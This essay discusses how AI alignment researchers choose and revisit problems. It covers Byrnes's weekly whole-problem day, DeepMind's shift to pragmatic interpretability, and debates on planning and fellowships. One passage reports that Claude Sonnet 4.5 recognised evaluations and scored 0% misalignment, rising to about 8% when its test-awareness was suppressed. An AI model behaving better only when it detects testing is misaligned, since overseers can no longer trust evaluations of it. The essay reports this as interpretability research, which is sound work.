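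A later commenter thought the story lacked two characters. The Time Buyer finds measures that won't work against the hardest version of the problem but delay disaster while Alice thinks. The Trip Canceler persuades everyone to postpone the trip or stay home. Both could pass Wentworth's test, since extra time helps with nearly any solution, even if the measures that provided it soon become obsolete. Tsvibt goes further and thinks stopping AGI capabilities research is more important than working on alignment.

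### A team that chose its problems again

A Google DeepMind group that studies how neural networks produce their behaviour, a field called mechanistic interpretability, recently went back to its final goal and chose new problems. It had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the group stopped making that its main aim.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many components that people can ideally interpret one by one. Researchers measured progress by how accurately a few components could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error meant, and the team felt it had learned little in the first six months.

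The team learned more by trying to use the technique. They had predicted that a classifier built from these components would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. The technique was good at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about. When researchers already knew what they wanted to find, simpler methods worked better. The team therefore moved most of its effort elsewhere.

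Sparse autoencoders would have passed Wentworth's test easily, since a readable account of any network would help with almost every plan. The test doesn't measure whether the work is succeeding, but Google DeepMind adds a check for that. Researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to AGI going well, and a "proxy task" they can measure on current models. They then ask whether success on the task would make them believe they were closer to the goal.

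In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how his team now narrows down its options. The team starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps what is on the critical path. From that, it keeps what interpretability researchers are especially good at, and then what they can test on today's models.

His leading example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers measured the difference between its internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The misalignment rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The subtraction itself might have introduced bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but worth checking.

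The team also limits how long it follows its curiosity. Its members aim to explore a new direction for two weeks before they look for a proxy task, and at least every few days they stop to ask what the big idea is and whether they are in a rabbit hole. If they want more time after the two weeks, they set a new deadline, extend only once, and ideally discuss the decision with someone outside the project. The team acknowledges that a group at Anthropic does well with much looser exploration, but credits this to unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

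All this depends on the team's expectation that the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current LLMs, at least if AGI comes soon. That belief puts the team in the position of the friend who gives the I-5 a 65 per cent chance. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, so he would fill in the table differently.

The researcher Richard Ngo criticized the approach in the comments. He argued that people who must explain in advance how their work will have an impact, preferably within ten years, will miss the most important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have given such an explanation. He also complained that "whole swathes of the field", mainly evaluations, alarming demonstrations and policy work, weren't even trying to do the kind of work that could solve misalignment. He considered the DeepMind approach more principled than those, but still a step in the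 same direction.

Shah answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" work, and that many people expect such work to reduce the risk substantially. Ngo later regretted the word because it lumped together work aimed at political results and engineering aimed at making models better aligned. He claimed that a contribution has to be principled to be reliably good, and that engineering helps only with luck, but he denied believing that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. Shah thought that almost any action could backfire, but that the expected benefit was still clearly positive.

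Google DeepMind's team responds to the charge of giving up by saying that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering but feels good about its chances of helping AGI go well. That is a fair reply, since reverse-engineering was only ever a means. But it doesn't answer the question a commenter asks in *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* Complete understanding might have guaranteed that an AI was honestly reporting its beliefs. The commenter can't see an equivalent for pragmatic interpretability, and wonders whether it only makes existing strategies somewhat stronger. The team can show that each project leads towards an intermediate goal, but it also needs to explain how those goals add up to safety.

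### When to look up and what to check

Byrnes sets aside Friday for the whole problem but gives no rule for deciding afterward whether the usual subject is still worth working on. Wentworth gives such a rule but doesn't say when to use it. The DeepMind team has both a schedule and a criterion, although it checks more often than Byrnes and against nearer-term goals.

Wentworth's test would give Byrnes's own research a mixed result. The research is narrow, since it depends on AGI being brain-like and mainly serves one of Byrnes's two plans. But few others are preparing for brain-like AGI, and a narrow piece of research is worth most to a group when nobody else has done the same work.

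## Who should do it, how often, and what the record shows

One day in five is 20 per cent of a researcher's working time, about double what Hamming estimated for his Friday afternoons. If the day produced nothing by itself, it would have to make the other four days 25 per cent more valuable to make up for the lost time (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Hamming's Friday afternoons would have to make the rest of the week about 11 per cent more valuable.

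Whether the day is worthwhile depends partly on how often projects stop serving the whole problem and how easily a review reveals this. Suppose a project stops serving the whole problem at a random moment, and the researcher drops it at the first review that reveals this. The comparison below between a weekly day and a monthly day uses invented chances of noticing.

| Chance that one review reveals the fault | Average time wasted, weekly day | Average time wasted, monthly day |
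|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 25% | 3.5 weeks | 15.2 weeks |

The weekly schedule takes 40 more days a year than a monthly one, or eight working weeks. If every review revealed the fault, those extra days would save only 1.7 weeks per fault, so projects would have to lose their purpose about five times a year to justify them. If each review had a 25 per cent chance of revealing the fault, they would save almost 12 weeks, and one failure a year would be enough. This calculation favours the weekly schedule, since a researcher who misses a fault one Friday may miss it the next for the same reason, but it also leaves out any research that Byrnes gets done on a new branch. Someone who only wants to check their direction could reasonably start with a day a month.

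Byrnes offers the habit as a correction for his own bias towards detail, and he tells readers to consider reversing the advice. One commenter on his post was pretty sure they needed to reverse it. Another is biased towards Level 5, the top of the stack. When they are absorbed in a narrow task they have already judged useful, returning to Level 5 reminds them how far the task is from saving the world. They care a great deal about saving it, but "the caring mostly leaks out" on the way down to the task. They might do better to think about the whole problem between projects, when they have to choose a direction anyway.

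A member of the team that runs LessWrong, the forum where Byrnes posted, thought the habit should apply equally to an organization like theirs. The team already held occasional strategy retreats, but had not thought of then working through a new direction in detail. A team also has an advantage over Byrnes, because colleagues with opposite biases can correct each other.

### Newcomers who start at the top

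Some people work only on the whole problem and never on a narrower part of it. *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, is for newcomers who arrive with one idea that supposedly solves everything, such as a simple goal to give an AI or a large diagram of boxes and lines. The page advises them to pick one subproblem and contribute something about it that was not obvious before. It also advises them to state their contribution so precisely that, if it is wrong, somebody can refute it today instead of waiting 20 years to see what happens.

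Newcomers can also look for flaws in other people's proposals. Most alignment proposals fail, so a critic who assumes a proposal is broken or incomplete is more often right than an inventor who assumes it works. The author also cites Robyn Dawes's advice that people find better solutions when they discuss a problem thoroughly before discussing any answers. Dawes observed that people break this rule more often as problems get harder. If anything, his advice is a reason to spend more time on the whole problem.

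A commenter doubted the main recommendation, arguing that several plausible approaches look more like solving everything at once because their parts don't match the subproblems that people in the field already recognize. One is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behaviour. For comparison, the commenter imagined a community that divides AI safety into robots that injure people, robots that offend people and robots that steal. When a visitor says the community needs a better theory of logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved), its members tell the visitor to start with a subproblem, like stopping robots from injuring people. The commenter admitted that the comparison was unfair.

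In a reply from around June 2016, the author agreed that the page was "problematic in present form" and had already edited it. The author thought they had tried too hard to rescue people who come up with a solution to alignment in 15 seconds, some of whom are prestigious. The author did not withdraw the advice, but accepted that "building a persistent edifice and defending it in detail is fine".

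Little of this conflicts with what Byrnes does on a Friday. He knows the standard objections, takes up nobody else's attention, and doesn't have to announce a solution. The commenter's argument is also another reason to set aside the day, because a researcher who never leaves one subproblem is unlikely to discover that the field has divided the problem badly.

The conflict does arise for a newcomer who plans to write a new solution sketch every week. Tsvibt's exercise of working out why existing proposals fail would suit them better, because they would still think about the whole problem, but as critics. If they later have a broad idea of their own, Arbital suggests they show exactly how it solves one clearly defined subproblem.

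### Starting work without a complete plan

Experienced researchers may face a different danger, which is that others will expect them to have a complete plan before they begin. Adam Jones described spending several weeks looking for plans to make AI safe that would "cover the whole problem", including the big obstacles that would remain after intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what people want. He found no very clear and well-publicized plans, or even very plausible stories.

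Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician, answered Jones in *Alignment is not all you need*. He thought looking for such plans was itself a mistake, because researchers have very little idea what AGI will look like, how it will be misaligned, or what they themselves will understand by then. A detailed plan, in his view, would tie them to what they already understand. He would rather they learned more, and he thinks work can be worth doing before anyone has a "complete story" of how it saves the world.

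In an experiment organized by Raemon, players of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* tried to plan every move of a level before making the first, and found it hard. Raemon presented this as a problem for alignment, where humanity may get only one attempt. Vaintrob was annoyed by the lesson others drew from the experiment. He thought it showed that people should try to avoid ever having to solve a complex problem in one attempt.

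Vaintrob also appeals to the history of physics. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists worked with a makeshift theory of permitted orbits that everyone admitted made no sense, and it helped lead them to quantum mechanics. He argues that people who keep testing and refining sloppy ideas can reach the same correct theory by many routes. A commenter objected that physicists have almost unlimited data and can easily check a theory. Vaintrob replied that people who study today's neural networks have even more data and can check their theories even more easily. That is a good answer for them, but not for Byrnes, who is preparing for a kind of AI that nobody has built. He can run few experiments that would reveal a mistake, so he has to rely more on questioning his own assumptions.

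Raemon agrees that real plans will not run from start to finish, but says that "plans are worthless, but planning is essential". Raemon asks researchers to have a clear story of how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem, and thinks most don't. Raemon's own plans start from those hard parts, but also have to include nearby goals that give reasonably good feedback. They cover the whole research agenda as concretely as possible, assuming no surprises, though Raemon expects some.

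Vaintrob's objection is a good one against requiring a complete plan before starting work. It hardly applies to Byrnes's weekly day, which can produce only a new doubt. It applies more to a solution sketch, because researchers may grow attached to what they have written. But a sketch that marks its gaps also shows which parts of the problem are unexplored, and Vaintrob wants people to work on those.

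### How common the problem is

Byrnes assessed only himself, but Dave Banerjee's *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* describes a wider group. Banerjee is a research associate at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme. He spoke one-to-one with about 75 people on five AI safety and governance fellowships. He thinks a large fraction of such researchers could not explain step by step how AI might cause a catastrophe, predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question, or write down their own view of the danger and notice where they were relying on somebody else's.

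He blames the way fellowships work. They last only 8 to 12 weeks, and most mentors expect fellows to carry out a project from the mentor's agenda. A future employer can read a paper, but can't easily judge whether an applicant understands the problem better. And few people on an elite programme want to tell their manager that they don't know why superintelligence would be dangerous.

These are impressions from career chats, feedback sessions and casual talk. Banerjee did not ask everyone the same questions, and he gives no count. He spoke mostly to people in governance and is less sure about technical researchers. He also says he may be projecting, because the description fits him too.

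The fault Banerjee describes also differs from Byrnes's. Byrnes could already explain how the nucleus incertus might matter to a good future, but by default he spent too little time questioning the explanation. Many of Banerjee's fellows have never worked out the upper levels of their stack, so they have nothing to revisit on a Friday. He suggests that they write out an argument for the danger without consulting anything, and investigate wherever they get stuck. They could also spend perhaps five hours a week reading one senior researcher until they can predict that person's views. That is 12.5 per cent of a 40-hour week, slightly more than the share Hamming set aside.

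Banerjee acknowledges that people may learn to see the whole problem by doing a lot of research. He thinks a fellowship that demands papers is probably better than one that produces 30 deeply confused people and no papers. He also limits his claim to fields like AI safety, where researchers still disagree on basic questions and get little feedback, unlike chemistry, where a researcher can do useful work without asking why the field matters.

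A commenter on his post had similarly advised the fellows of another programme to understand the "entire stack of motivations" for their work, and to change topic if some part of it turned out to be unsound. The commenter thought this was practical because newcomers to alignment can catch up with a new subfield fairly quickly, but also warned that this attitude is "somewhat associated with becoming a crackpot". To guard against that, the commenter recommended that fellows break their plans into small steps, explain their ideas often and help with other people's research.

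Wentworth claims in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field concentrates on easy problems, which also suggests that misdirected work is common. But he mostly takes the claim as given and expects many people to disagree.

Researchers don't agree on which projects are misdirected, so counting them would not settle the matter. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes remarks that practically everyone working towards safe AGI, himself included, thinks many of the others have projects whose success would make things worse.

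### Byrnes's own record

When Byrnes described the habit in August 2021, he had kept it up for many months, but he named no results from it.

Until May 2022 he spent nearly all his working time on a series of 15 posts introducing brain-like AGI safety. The series began as the background section of a technical post and grew into a reorganization of almost everything he had thought about since 2019. After a summer of catching up, he spent very roughly 45 per cent of his time on his main project, finding the brain circuits behind human social instincts, 45 per cent on other research and 10 per cent on outreach. Almost all of the time on the main project that year went to reading neuroscience. The other research included a set of posts about how people should deploy AGI, which he wrote to force himself to think about the question. It also included emails and blog comments, which he had not counted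 towards his Fridays in 2021, so we can't tell from the percentages how much time he spent near the top of the stack. He was happy with the division and planned to keep it.

He skipped his review of 2023. The 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* reports a "banner year" in neuroscience, in which he finally sketched how instincts such as compassion and spite might work. He also wrote that he had been so deep in neuroscience that he had a "huge backlog" of big-picture questions, including what reward function a brain-like AGI should have, how developers should train and test it, and what they should do with it. The neuroscience was meant to help answer these questions. He put the neuroscience on hold and planned to return to it only after thinking hard about what he wanted from it.

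A working day every week should have kept that backlog down. Byrnes may have dropped the habit, kept it but found one day in five too little, or thought of new questions faster than he could deal with them. His reviews of 2022, 2024 and 2025 don't mention the weekly day, so it's unclear which of these happened. The 2025 review lists to-do lists, wall calendars, time-tracking software, checklists and an "accountability buddy" as parts of his working routine, but the list ends in "etc.", so the omission doesn't show that he had dropped the weekly day.

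In 2025 he spent most of the year on the whole problem instead of one day a week. He wrote that his 2024 research had felt like zipping down a street, while working directly on alignment felt like wading through waist-deep mud. He said he ended the year still in the mud, though in "a noticeably different part" of it.

His reasons for finding neuroscience easier than alignment had partly changed. In 2021 he had complained of interrupted curiosity and unfamiliar reading. Now he complained of too little evidence, though he still missed the assurance that an answer exists. He still found alignment slow, even though working on it all year removes most of the interruptions. Setting aside time can help a researcher work on the hard questions, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

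Some of Byrnes's useful corrections that year came from elsewhere. A coworker, Seth Herd, caught a critical mistake in an early draft about social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote it completely. A reader's patient scepticism in the comments led directly to another post. In January, Byrnes had spent a week on the genetics of heritability because a book had made him curious. The topic did not look very relevant to alignment, but by December he thought the week had been very fruitful. A strict rule against detours might have kept him from spending it that way.

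For 2026, as for 2025, he planned to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or prove that no solution exists, or at least to make progress towards one or the other. As in his earlier reviews, he invited anyone who thought he should spend his time differently to make their case.

The evidence for the habit is testimony from Byrnes and Hamming, who each judged their own routine and couldn't compare it with the work they would have done otherwise. A proper experiment would randomly assign similar researchers to keep the day or not, then have judges who didn't know who had kept it assess their projects a few years later. It would be easy to count the projects each group abandoned, but the judges would also have to agree on which ones should have been abandoned, and alignment researchers currently disagree about that.
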